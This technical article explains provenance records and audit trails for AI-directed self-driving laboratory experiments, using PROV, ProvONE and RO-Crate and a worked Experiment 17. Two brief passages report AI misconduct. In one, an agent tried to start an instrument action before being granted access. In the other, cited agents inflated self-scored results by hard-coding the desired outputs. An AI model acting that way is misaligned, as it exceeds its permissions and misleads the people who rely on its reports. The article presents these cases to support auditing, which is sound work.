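# Provenance Tracking and Audit Trails for AI-Directed Experiments

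## What an AI-directed experiment is and what its record must answer

An AI-directed experiment is a physical experiment that a program chooses and robots or automated instruments carry out. These experiments usually take place in self-driving laboratories, where the results of each experiment inform the software's next choice. Such laboratories now operate in chemistry, materials science and biology. For example, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot first built for drug discovery, and used it to study brewer's yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

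Anyone who relies on the results of an AI-directed experiment needs two kinds of record. Provenance is the record of the things, processes, and people or programs that produced a result. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what created, changed or deleted data, and when. A chemist who chose an experiment can often explain the choice months later, but if a program chose it overnight and a robot ran it, the explanation has to come from what the software and instruments stored at the time.

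### Once round the loop

*Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, describes a self-driving laboratory as digital tools and automated hardware working towards one objective. The digital tools make predictions and propose experiments, and the hardware carries out the experiments. Older high-throughput laboratories also had robots, but they mostly lacked software that chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one.

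The loop starts when a person sets an objective. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple case from commercial equipment. Their system had to mix red, yellow and blue food dye with water, to a total of 250 µL, until the mixture absorbed light the same way as a target sample. In each round, the system chose the volumes of the three dyes and the water.

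Once an experiment is chosen, software called an orchestrator turns it into commands and schedules them on instruments. In *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), language models write a chemical procedure as structured steps, and rule-based code translates the steps into the file that drives the robot. The team kept language models out of most of that translation because rule-based code did it without error and language models might make mistakes. The experiment therefore exists in two written forms, the structured steps and the robot's file, before any liquid moves.

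Qin and colleagues' robot then carries out the experiment. It picks up a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the four liquids into a well, and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and pushing it out again. A plate reader then measures how much light the well absorbs at three wavelengths.

Analysis turns the readings into values a program can compare. With dyes this is a short calculation, but analysis can require judgement. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested oxidants for making an azo dye. The hypochlorite mixtures used up nearly all the starting material but made far less product than potassium permanganate. An analysis based only on how much starting material was used up would have favoured the wrong conditions.

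The program then chooses again, using the new result along with the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues' system completed 48 rounds in about four hours without human intervention. A series like this, with one objective and earlier results informing later choices, is called a campaign.

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop mathematically. At round *t* the chooser has a history *h<sub>t</sub>* of past actions and observations. It selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>* from *A(h<sub>t</sub>)*, the set of experiments feasible given that history, and the laboratory returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. The pair (*a<sub>t</sub>*, *o<sub>t</sub>*) is added to the history for the next round. A bad entry matters so much in a campaign because it is an input to every later choice.

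### Three kinds of chooser

The simplest chooser is a fixed script, a list of conditions that someone writes in advance and the instrument works through whatever the results. A fixed script alone does not make a laboratory self-driving, but scripts run a good deal of automated science. Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, examined about 118,000 time-stamped events from scanning probe microscopy, which maps a surface with a fine tip. They found 7,309 chains in which the instrument repeated one measurement program at one position, the longest with 4,096 repetitions. For an experiment like that, the script explains most of why each measurement was chosen.

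An optimizer calculates its choice from the results so far. The most common kind in chemistry, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried conditions and how uncertain each prediction is. It then gives higher scores to conditions with promising predictions and to those whose results would be informative. In the dye campaigns, the optimizer began with 12 random mixtures and calculated the other 36 one at a time.

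The third kind is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools. Qin and colleagues ran one, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on the same robot and the same three targets. It could run Python code any number of times before submitting a mixture. In every campaign it started with equal parts of all four liquids, then tried each liquid pure, and then fitted its own models. It matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 rounds. The Bayesian optimizer needed 21 and 34 for the first two and had not matched the third after 48. One campaign per target and method is too little evidence to rank the two with confidence. They differ more clearly in the records they produce, since the optimizer leaves a calculation, while the agent leaves a conversation with a written rationale for each mixture, which the team saved.

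Real systems often combine the two. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the program for a Bayesian optimization campaign and supervise it. The program runs the repetitive loop with constant settings and returns control to the agents when something needs interpretation or revision. Over five days and 23 flow-chemistry experiments, the system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59%.

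The system's design determines what chose the twelfth experiment in such a campaign. In the design described in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), the optimizer only advises, and the AI agent commits to the next experiment and may override the advice. A list of the laboratory's installed software would not show what made the choice. Kalinin and colleagues therefore want every recorded action to include its control source, whether a person, the instrument's own feedback, a fixed script, an optimizer, a learned policy, an AI agent or some mixture. Their archive had no such field. About half of the measuring time fell outside the hours of 8:00 to 18:00, which suggests a lot of unattended running, but the files do not show who or what was in control.

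### Experiment 17 and the four questions

In a hypothetical campaign to raise the yield of a catalysed reaction, the best result so far is 60%. For Experiment 17, a language-model agent requests the next reaction from a Bayesian optimizer, which proposes 50 µL of catalyst stock at 80 °C. The agent accepts the proposal and sends it to a robot, but the robot delivers 44 µL and heats to 76 °C. The measured yield is 62%.

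On its face this is a new record. But the reaction that gave 62% is not the one the software chose, and a colleague who repeats it at 50 µL and 80 °C will be running a different experiment. Worse, if the software pairs the 62% with the planned conditions, the optimizer will fit its model to an experiment that nobody ran. Sorting this out takes answers to four questions:

1. Why did the software choose this experiment?
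2. Which model version made the choice, and with which inputs?
3. What did the hardware do?
4. Has the record changed since?

The first question has two parts here, because the optimizer made a proposal and the AI agent accepted it. Answering it requires a decision record, which is what the system stored about a choice at the time: the goal, evidence, options, rule or model, choice and approval. Without one, people have to guess why a choice was made. In the microscopy sessions that people seem to have paced by hand, operators often retook an image of the same area with different settings, and these retries took up 31.8% of the measuring time. Each retry implies that somebody judged the earlier image inadequate, but the archive contains no reason for any of them.

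The record needs the model's inputs as much as its name. Qin and colleagues deliberately did not tell their AI agent that the task concerned colour, and its prompt described an abstract problem in *x* and *y*. Someone who had the saved rationales but not the prompt might wonder why the model made no use of what chemists know about dyes.

For the third question, it helps to distinguish a setpoint, the value a device was told to reach, from a readback, the value its sensor reported. In Experiment 17, the heater's setpoint is 80 °C and its readback is 76 °C. A laboratory may have the setpoint but only part of the readback. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, includes a temperature curve for an incubator with a 60 °C setpoint. Gaps in the curve mark periods without logging, which many records leave unmarked.

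Liu and colleagues report a real example of the fourth. A researcher approved a campaign with a limit of 20 injections into the measuring instrument. About twenty minutes later, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The reason was innocent and the team reported the change openly, but a reader with only the final record would assume that the limit of 30 had gone through the approval step.

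### Logs, audit trails and provenance

People use the terms for these records loosely, but a laboratory can have one kind of record and lack another. A log is the simplest kind, a list of events that a program writes as it runs, usually with timestamps. A record can still be a log even if people can edit it afterwards.

An audit trail has to meet a higher standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) defines it as a "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record" that lets someone reconstruct how an electronic record was created, changed or deleted. Its example is a run on a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates a mixture and shows its components as peaks. The trail for that run should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings the software used to measure the peaks, and details of any reprocessing.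 The guidance covers drug manufacturing and is non-binding even there, so a university laboratory may not follow any similar standard.

A newer definition for clinical trials, reproduced in Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 Glossary*, explicitly covers both automated and manual actions and adds that the trail should show "where applicable, why". That "why" applies to entries and changes in data, so a trail could meet the definition by recording why someone corrected a yield from 26% to 62%, without recording why anyone ran the reaction at 80 °C.

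Provenance links the 62% to a measurement file, the file to a vial, the vial to a robot run, and the run to a proposal and the earlier results it was based on. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a general vocabulary for such links. Prospective provenance is the plan of what should happen (50 µL and 80 °C for Experiment 17), and retrospective provenance is the record of what did happen (44 µL and 76 °C).

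Laboratories usually store parts of this information in two kinds of software. Researchers or programs record procedures, observations and results in an electronic laboratory notebook (ELN). A laboratory information management system (LIMS) tracks samples, test requests and results through a laboratory. The table shows how each record of Experiment 17 could be well kept and still leave a gap.

| Record | What it could contain for Experiment 17 | What could still be missing |
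|---|---|---|
| Robot log | Commands sent, 76 °C readback | The reason for the experiment |
| Audit trail | Who or what entered the 62%, and every later edit | The delivered volume, if no device measured it |
| Prospective provenance | 50 µL at 80 °C, and the steps to follow | Any departure from the plan |
| Retrospective provenance | 44 µL at 76 °C, with links to the vial and data file | The alternatives the optimizer scored lower |
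| ELN | The procedure and a note of the new best yield | The model version and its inputs |
| LIMS | The vial's identity, the test request and the 62% | How the AI agent came to accept the proposal |

Such gaps are common. Kalinin and colleagues' archive documented the instrument in detail, but only about 20% of the records could be matched to a particular material, because sample histories tend to stay with the visiting users. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, observe that conventional experimental records typically include actions and outputs but omit the deliberation behind them. To address this, they kept every message between the scientist and the AI agents, and among the agents, during more than 50 hours of experiments at an X-ray source.

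### Why the record matters

One reason is ordinary scientific checking. The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test materials through the night, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Sisson (2026) recounts in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Outsiders can investigate such questions only as far as the available data allow.

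After an accident, the record must also show which step failed. Suppose the heater in Experiment 17 had run far too hot. The model might have proposed a dangerous temperature, a safety check might have failed to block it, or the heater might have overshot a sensible setpoint, and each failure has a different remedy. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose recording every proposal, safety decision, command and device response as a separate linked event, so that an investigator can tell a wrong proposal from a blocked action or a device failure. They have built an initial control layer but have not yet validated the whole system on hardware. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, Google's wet-laboratory researchers already keep video and action logs of robot runs so that people can trace what happened.

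The record should also include near misses. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the AI agent made 465 tool calls, and software checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In one, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had switched on its access to the instrument. Nothing went wrong, but anyone deciding how much freedom to give the system next time would want to know about the attempt. Kalinin and colleagues likewise argue for recording aborted runs, warnings and safety interlocks, which a folder of successful results leaves out.

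The sources on misuse cover falsified data more than dangerous chemistry. The FDA wants activities to be traceable to a specific individual, and says an audit trail can track attempts to access a system or to rename or delete a file. By 2018 its inspectors were finding data-integrity violations increasingly often, and the agency had responded with warning letters, import alerts and court-enforced agreements. AI agents can falsify results too. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Zhong and co-workers in which agents inflated their results when allowed to score themselves, in some cases by writing the desired outputs directly into the code. The remedy included a second AI agent that checked each claimed gain against the record of how the first had obtained it.

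Dangerous experiments are harder to catch this way. Liu and colleagues say their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Their system attributes actions to the project's logged-in owner, so an investigator could find the account behind a harmful request, though perhaps only after the robot had carried it out.

Faulty steps also force laboratories to withdraw results. During one of Möller and colleagues' campaigns, the measurement of how droplets sit on a surface failed partway through, and the AI agent found and corrected the fault. Someone then has to work out which earlier values the fault affected. Under the FDA's rule, drug makers keep an invalidated result in the full record, along with the investigation report that justifies setting it aside. If a laboratory discovers that its pipette has been delivering 44 µL instead of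 50 µL, it needs to correct Experiment 17 and every other run that used the pipette. It also needs to review the experiments that the optimizer later proposed using those results, even the ones that ran perfectly.

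## The W3C PROV model of where a result came from

Several programs store the records of Experiment 17 in different formats. PROV lets software join these records into one graph. According to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, PROV grew out of a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) group that collected use cases in 2009 and 2010. W3C chartered a working group in 2011, and on 30 April 2013 it published twelve documents, four of them as formal Recommendations.

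The group's examples are mostly about newspaper charts, blog posts and reports, but the model is not specific to any field and is still in use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the most mature standard vocabulary for causal history. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover AI agents.

### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's data model, *PROV-DM* (2013), has three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital, conceptual or other thing with some fixed aspects, such as a vial, a data file or a proposal. An activity, such as a robot run or a calculation, happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for another agent's activity. The term is much broader than "AI agent" and covers people, organisations and ordinary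 software. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) adds inanimate objects.

The words "fixed aspects" matter in a laboratory because things there keep changing. W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, and the drive as the activity that used the first and generated the second. Likewise, a results table that gains a row after every experiment needs a new identifier for each version.

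Seven core relations connect the three types. Their names are in the past tense because PROV describes what has happened. Each relation points from the later thing to what it depended on.

| Relation | What it connects | In Experiment 17 |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity to an entity it began to utilize | The measurement to the vial |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An entity to the activity that produced it | The vial of product to the robot run |
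| `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity to another that affected it | The robot's instructions to the proposal |
| `wasInformedBy` | An activity to another whose output it used | The measurement to the robot run |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An activity to an agent with a role in it | The robot run to the robot |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An entity to an agent responsible for it | The proposal to the optimizer |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | An agent to the agent it acted for | The AI agent to the scientist |

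Derivation is a stronger claim than use. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but people would not normally say the painting was derived from it. PROV sets no test for whether one entity affected another, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

The `wasInformedBy` relation is shorthand for one activity using something that another generated, without naming the thing. The relation is not transitive: if A informed B and B informed C, A did not necessarily inform C. For example, an orchestrator that runs all night as a single activity might send vial 16 for measurement in the evening and receive the proposal for Experiment 17 after midnight. The proposal informed the orchestrator and the orchestrator informed the measurement, but the measurement was over before the proposal existed. A laboratory can avoid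 this ambiguity by recording each job as a separate activity.

### Experiment 17 in PROV notation

W3C also defined PROV-N, a notation for people to read. The encoding of Experiment 17 begins with the entities:

```
entity(results16, [ex:best_yield_percent=60])
entity(proposal17, [ex:catalyst_uL=50, ex:temperature_C=80])
entity(order17, [prov:type='prov:Plan',
                 ex:catalyst_uL=50, ex:temperature_C=80])
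entity(vial17)
entity(readings17, [ex:catalyst_uL=44, ex:temperature_C=76])
entity(yield17, [ex:percent=62])
```

Here `results16` is the results table after sixteen experiments, `order17` is the set of instructions the AI agent sends to the robot, and `vial17` is the vial of product. The prefix `ex:` marks attributes the laboratory defined itself.

PROV has standard agent types for people, organisations and running software. A robot does not fit neatly into any of them, so its type stays blank, which PROV allows.

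```
agent(scientist, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ai_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(optimizer, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(robot)
```

The proposal and its acceptance are separate activities. A dash marks an optional detail left out, such as a time.

```
activity(propose17)
used(propose17, results16, -)
wasGeneratedBy(proposal17, propose17, -)
wasAssociatedWith(propose17, optimizer, -)

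activity(accept17)
used(accept17, proposal17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(order17, accept17, -)
wasDerivedFrom(order17, proposal17)
wasAssociatedWith(accept17, ai_agent, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_agent, scientist, accept17)
```

The physical work takes two more:

```
activity(run17)
used(run17, order17, -)
wasAssociatedWith(run17, robot, order17)
wasGeneratedBy(vial17, run17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(readings17, run17, -)

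activity(measure17)
used(measure17, vial17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(yield17, measure17, -)
wasDerivedFrom(yield17, vial17)
```

The instructions appear twice in the description of `run17`. In the `wasAssociatedWith` line, `order17` is the plan, which in PROV means a set of actions or steps that an agent intended to follow. The separate `used` line records that the robot read the instructions. Without this line, a query that follows influences would miss the plan, because PROV's rules infer an influence from the agent to the activity but none from the plan.

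The plan holds the prospective provenance, and `readings17` holds the retrospective provenance. W3C suggests that people can check what happened against a recorded plan. PROV does not make this comparison or specify the plan's format. ProvONE, an extension of PROV for workflows, adds more structure for describing plans.

The Python library prov implements the data model, so an orchestrator could write these statements automatically as it works.

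### From the 62% back to the proposal

Suppose a colleague wants to know which proposal led to the 62% yield. A program can start at `yield17` and alternate between two steps, finding the activity that generated an entity and then finding what that activity used:

1. `measure17` generated `yield17` and used `vial17`.
2. `run17` generated `vial17` and used `order17`.
3. `accept17` generated `order17` and used `proposal17`.
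4. `propose17` generated `proposal17` and used `results16`.

The third line answers the question, and the fourth gives the data behind the proposal. The program can also look up the agents associated with each activity. For `accept17`, it finds the AI agent, and from there the scientist.

The only conditions on this walk are 50 µL and 80 °C, which the robot did not deliver. `run17` generated `readings17` alongside the vial, so a program that only moves backwards never reaches the readings and would pair the 62% with the wrong conditions. When the query reaches `run17`, it needs to collect everything else that the run generated. Alternatively, the laboratory can create an entity for the completed row of the results table, derived from both `yield17` and `readings17`, and give that row to the optimizer.

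How far a query traces back also depends on which relations it follows. A query that followed only `wasDerivedFrom` would stop at the vial, because the encoding has no derivation link from the vial to the instructions, and PROV does not infer one from use and generation. A similar gap can appear beyond `results16`. PROV can represent a table as a collection and link it to its rows with `hadMember`, but W3C does not count membership as an influence, so the query has to follow `hadMember` explicitly to reach the earlier experiments.

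Experiment 17 produces a small graph, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that dozens of calls, several sub-agents and searches over thousands of documents produce one that is hard to query in real time. It suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. That would help a program that must approve an action within moments, but an auditor working months later may need details the summaries left out.

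### What the constraints check

PROV statements can be inconsistent with each other. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) gives rules for detecting these inconsistencies. A graph that satisfies the rules is valid, meaning it describes a consistent history.

If a laboratory used the name `run17` for both the robot run and its data file, type constraints would catch the error, since nothing can be both an activity and an entity. An agent, however, can also be an activity or an entity, so the laboratory can declare the AI agent as an entity and record its provenance, including the model version. Impossibility constraints forbid certain patterns, such as an entity that is a more specific version of itself.

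Uniqueness constraints require statements about the same event to agree. If the description of `run17` gives one start time and a separate `wasStartedBy` statement gives another, the graph is invalid. This could happen without falsification if the orchestrator and the robot used different clocks.

Event-ordering constraints require an entity to be generated no later than it is used, and a derived entity to be generated strictly after its source. A checker turns each requirement into an arrow between events and rejects the graph if the arrows form a loop with at least one "strictly after" arrow. Suppose the laboratory kept a single identifier, `results`, for its growing table. The proposal derives from `results`, the yield derives from the proposal through the run, and `results` derives from the yield. If the record states all three derivations, the checker finds the loop. If it contains only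 `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` statements, the checker can miss the same mistake, because those relations alone do not require an activity to read its input before producing its output.

The ordering check also ignores clock times, since records from different systems may not share a timeline. A graph can therefore be valid even if the measurement has an earlier timestamp than the run that made the sample. De Nies allows software to flag such a case as suspicious.

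Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides designed ProvValidator, an online service that tests documents against these rules. W3C recommends validation but does not require it, so a file in PROV format may never have been checked.

### Bundles and conflicting accounts

The robot's software and the notebook may give different accounts of the same run. PROV can keep them apart in bundles. A bundle is a named set of statements that is itself an entity, so it can have provenance of its own:

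```
bundle robot_record
  entity(readings17, [ex:catalyst_uL=44, ex:temperature_C=76])
  wasGeneratedBy(readings17, run17, -)
endBundle

entity(robot_record, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(robot_record, robot)
```

If a notebook bundle gives the volume in `readings17` as 50 µL and another source gives a different volume, an auditor can see where each number came from and judge which source was better placed to record the actual volume. W3C calls this "provenance of provenance".

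A validator will not detect the disagreement, because it checks each bundle separately. Merging the bundles would not expose it either, because an attribute may have several values, as W3C's *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (2013) explains. The merged entity would still be valid with both 44 and 50. A laboratory that wants one delivered volume per run has to add that rule itself.

### Aliquots, retries and proposals nobody ran

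Chemists often split a sample into aliquots, smaller portions for separate tests. If the robot divides all of `vial17` into two, the split is an activity that uses the vial and generates two new entities:

```
activity(split17)
used(split17, vial17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(aliquotA, split17, -)
wasGeneratedBy(aliquotB, split17, -)
wasDerivedFrom(aliquotA, vial17)
wasDerivedFrom(aliquotB, vial17)
wasInvalidatedBy(vial17, split17, -)
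```

The last line records that the original sample no longer exists. In PROV, an activity consumes an entity when it both uses and invalidates it. The measurement should then point to the aliquot that went into the instrument. If `aliquotB` later spoils in storage, the graph distinguishes it from `aliquotA`, but a fault in `run17` can still be traced to both.

PROV's `specializationOf` relation links a more specific description of a thing to a more general one. It does not fit an aliquot and its source vial, because a specialization takes on every attribute of the general entity and cannot outlast it. An aliquot has a smaller volume than the vial it came from and can remain after the vial is empty.

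Retries need one activity per attempt. Suppose the robot's first attempt to dispense the catalyst fails with an error message and the robot tries again:

```
activity(dispense17a, [ex:status="failed"])
entity(error17)
wasGeneratedBy(error17, dispense17a, -)
wasEndedBy(dispense17a, error17, -, -)

activity(dispense17b)
wasStartedBy(dispense17b, error17, dispense17a, -)
```

The error message ended one attempt and triggered the other. PROV has no standard way to mark a failure, so `ex:status` is the laboratory's own label, and another laboratory's software may not recognize it. The failed attempt may also have left some catalyst in the vial. If so, the graph should include the partly filled vial as an entity that `dispense17a` generated and `dispense17b` used. Otherwise, the graph would not show the possible extra dose.

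PROV is less suited to recording a proposal that nobody ran. The laboratory can record the proposal as an entity that the optimizer generated, but PROV has no relation for something that did not happen. If the record shows no activity that used the proposal, the AI agent may have rejected it, or the record of the run may be missing. The laboratory should not create an activity for a run that never took place, because PROV's rules would imply that it started and ended. It is better to record the rejection as an activity that used the proposal and generated a note of the reason. If new results made the proposal obsolete, the laboratory can record its invalidation, as W3C does in its example of a drinks offer that expires at the end of happy hour.

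### Responsibility and accountability

PROV includes agents because people judge information partly by who or what produced it. W3C's examples include software as well as people. A calculation by an established software library may be more reliable than one by a program written for a single use. An agent is "responsible" in PROV if it had a role worth knowing about, even if nobody would blame it for a mistake. A grammar checker can therefore be an agent in the preparation of a document.

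In Experiment 17, the AI agent accepted the proposal on the scientist's behalf. Under PROV's rules, the `actedOnBehalfOf` statement implies that the scientist was also associated with `accept17`. This association means that she gave the agent authority for the activity and kept some responsibility for the outcome, but it does not show that she saw or approved the proposal.

Delegation can form longer chains. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C says that PROV does not make explicit "who bears responsibility and to what degree". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats following these links as equivalent to reconstructing the chain of people and programs behind an action. An investigator needs the resulting list of parties, but it does not show how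 to divide the blame among them.

The list can also be incomplete. Without the `actedOnBehalfOf` line, the graph would still be valid, but it would link only the AI agent to the decision. Whether the scientist, her employer or the software's supplier is accountable depends on the laboratory's rules, the law, and facts such as who set the temperature limit and who had authority to approve the run. A laboratory still needs evidence of those facts when it labels the software an agent, and it can store some of that evidence in the graph, for example by recording an approval as an entity that `accept17` used.

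### Valid, complete and true

W3C's *Semantics* shows that every valid graph has a model, meaning at least one possible history that fits it, but the actual history may be different. Suppose someone swapped vials 16 and 17 before the measurement. The graph would still show that `measure17` used `vial17`. It would satisfy every constraint and appear complete, but it would be false. Only outside evidence, such as a barcode scan or a fresh analysis of the vial, could reveal the error.

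A graph can also contain only true statements and be of little use. If the laboratory deleted `accept17` and every statement that mentions it, the graph would still be valid and would still show that the instructions derive from the proposal, but it would no longer record the decision to accept the proposal. A graph containing only the statement `entity(yield17)` would also be valid.

W3C presents incomplete provenance as a feature because organisations can share what they have and leave out the rest. Completeness must therefore be measured against a list of what a particular reader needs. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, includes a completeness test that identifies the required roles and any missing evidence. A self-driving laboratory could require every run to have instructions, an acceptance and a set of device readings. Even then, the test would show only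 that the readings exist, and a faulty sensor could have produced them.

### Why "used" does not mean "caused"

The statement `used(propose17, results16, -)` means that the optimizer began using the table of earlier results, and that the table could affect the calculation from then on. It does not show that the 60% result, or any other row, made the optimizer choose 80 °C. Under PROV's rules, `used` implies that the table influenced the activity, but W3C defines influence as the capacity to have an effect.

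*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) examines the problem in PROV's predecessor, the Open Provenance Model, which described its links as causal. Cheney compared these links with a formal definition of an actual cause. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if both happened and changing the first, perhaps while holding some other conditions fixed, would have changed the second. By that standard, some links in a provenance graph are not causes. Following every link backwards finds all the possible causes but may also include many things that made no difference. Finding the actual causes is much harder computationally, and Cheney concluded that simple link-following rules cannot do it in general.

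The missing information is how each step turns inputs into outputs. Cheney gives a two-step program in which *Y* = *X* + 1 and *Z* = 2*Y*. If *X* is 1, a record of the run contains the values 1, 2 and 4. A reader can work out what *Z* would have been if somebody had set *Y* to 5 only if the record also includes the rule that *Z* is twice *Y*. Similarly, a reader cannot work out from the graph of Experiment 17 what the yield would have been at the planned 50 µL and 80 °C.

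Someone with an optimizer's stored program and data could remove one earlier result, rerun the calculation and see whether the proposal changes. *Agent libOS* describes a related method for AI agents called AttriGuard, which replays a tool call under altered conditions to infer whether the user's intent caused the call. *Agent libOS* does not claim that its own links show causation, since they record only how events and files connect.

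An AI agent's reasons are also hard to record in PROV because they depend on what its inputs meant. The agent might have read the proposal alongside a note that the catalyst decomposes when hot. PROV can record that `accept17` used both, but it has no standard relation for evidence that supports or contradicts a choice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, proposes adding relations for support and contradiction, since a program can establish them only by comparing the content of the evidence with that of the claim.

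## Recording workflows and packaging them: ProvONE and RO-Crate

PROV can point to the plan for Experiment 17, and ProvONE adds terms for what the plan contains, such as its steps and the connections between them. RO-Crate packages an experiment's files with a description of what they are and where they came from.

### Plans and executions in ProvONE

ProvONE was designed for scientific workflows, in which programs pass data to one another. It was developed within DataONE, a network of archives for earth and environmental data. In ProvONE, a program is a step that can run, and a workflow is a program made up of smaller ones. Each program has ports where inputs enter and outputs leave. A channel connects one program's output port to another's input port.

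A robot procedure can count as a program, and a vial can pass through a port, since PROV entities may be physical. This is part of the plan for the campaign:

```
entity(campaign, [prov:type='provone:Workflow'])
entity(react, [prov:type='provone:Program'])
entity(measure, [prov:type='provone:Program'])
provone:hasSubProgram(campaign, react)
provone:hasSubProgram(campaign, measure)

entity(react_in, [prov:type='provone:Port'])
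entity(react_out, [prov:type='provone:Port'])
entity(measure_in, [prov:type='provone:Port'])
provone:hasInPort(react, react_in)
provone:hasOutPort(react, react_out)
provone:hasInPort(measure, measure_in)

entity(transfer, [prov:type='provone:Channel'])
provone:connectsTo(react_out, transfer)
provone:connectsTo(measure_in, transfer)
```

An execution is a PROV activity that represents one run of a program. The robot's work on Experiment 17 looks like this:

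```
activity(run17, [prov:type='provone:Execution'])
wasAssociatedWith(run17, robot, react)
used(run17, order17, -, [provone:hadInPort='react_in'])
wasGeneratedBy(vial17, run17, -, [provone:hadOutPort='react_out'])
wasGeneratedBy(readings17, run17, -)
```

The plan for `run17` is now `react`, the general procedure that every experiment in the campaign follows. The values 50 µL and 80 °C are in `order17`, which came in through a port.

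Software can now compare the plan with what happened by looking for an execution of each program in `campaign`. If a program has none, the laboratory skipped the step or lost the record. The software can also find executions that match no program, which suggest that somebody improvised. The ports show whether the vial that reached the measurement was the one that left the reaction.

Experiment 17 would pass all these checks because every planned step ran in the right order. The problem is in the values, and ProvONE has no rule for comparing them. The laboratory has to write a rule that subtracts `order17` from `readings17`, giving −6 µL and −4 °C, and then applies a tolerance to each difference. With tolerances of 2 µL and 5 °C, the rule would flag the volume and pass the temperature.

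Software workflows have less need for such a rule because a program uses the exact value it receives, while a heater set to 80 may reach only 76.

ProvONE also has competitors. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2024) note in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* that several groups have extended PROV for workflows. These extensions divide workflows differently, so they do not work together directly, and typically only one workflow system supports each.

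### RO-Crate: a folder and its description

A crate is usually a folder containing a file called `ro-crate-metadata.json`. The file is in JSON-LD, a text format in which each item has an identifier and can point to other items, so the file describes a graph. Most of its terms come from Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing things on the web.

The description covers data entities, which are the files and folders themselves, and contextual entities, such as people, instruments and places, which help explain the data. Version 1.2 introduced "detached" crates, which have no folder and consist of a description that points to data online, according to eScience Lab's *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released* (2025).

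RO-Crate does not require the description to list every file, and leaves full inventories and integrity checks to other packaging schemes such as BagIt. Someone could change the yield in a results file, or delete a file that the description never mentioned, and the crate could still be valid.

RO-Crate 1.3, the current version, was released on 23 June 2026. *Announcing RO-Crate 1.3* (Chadwick, 2026) explains that the main change is to the web identifiers behind four workflow terms. Two of these, `input` and `output`, have had a different identifier in each of the last three versions. Software that queries the crate as a graph therefore has to recognise all three, or it will find no inputs in some older records.

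### Three profiles for recording runs

RO-Crate itself provides little guidance on how to describe a run. Communities add that detail in profiles, which specify the types and properties a reader can rely on. The Workflow Run RO-Crate group has three profiles, each building on the one before. Leo and colleagues describe version 0.5 of all three.

| Profile | What it requires | Workflow needed? |
|---|---|---|
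| Process Run Crate | Each tool, and an action for each time it ran | No |
| Workflow Run Crate | Also a main workflow, and an action for its run | Yes |
| Provenance Run Crate | Also an action for each tool run inside the workflow | Yes |

Workflow Run RO-Crate's *Workflow Run Crate* also lets a laboratory define the workflow's inputs and outputs as formal parameters. A property called `exampleOfWork` links each actual value to the parameter it filled. For Experiment 17, this would link the 80 °C in the instructions to a parameter called "temperature". The laboratory would have to record the 76 °C as an output of the run.

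*Provenance Run Crate*, the most detailed Workflow Run RO-Crate profile, links planned steps to executed ones. A `HowToStep` is a step in the plan, a `ControlAction` is the execution of that step, and a `CreateAction` is a run of the tool. One step can have several tool runs. If the robot fails to dispense the catalyst and then succeeds on a second try, the record can show a failed run and a successful run within a single successful step. When a workflow skips a step because a condition was not met, the profile recommends leaving out the action. A reader then cannot tell a skipped step from a missing record without checking the condition.

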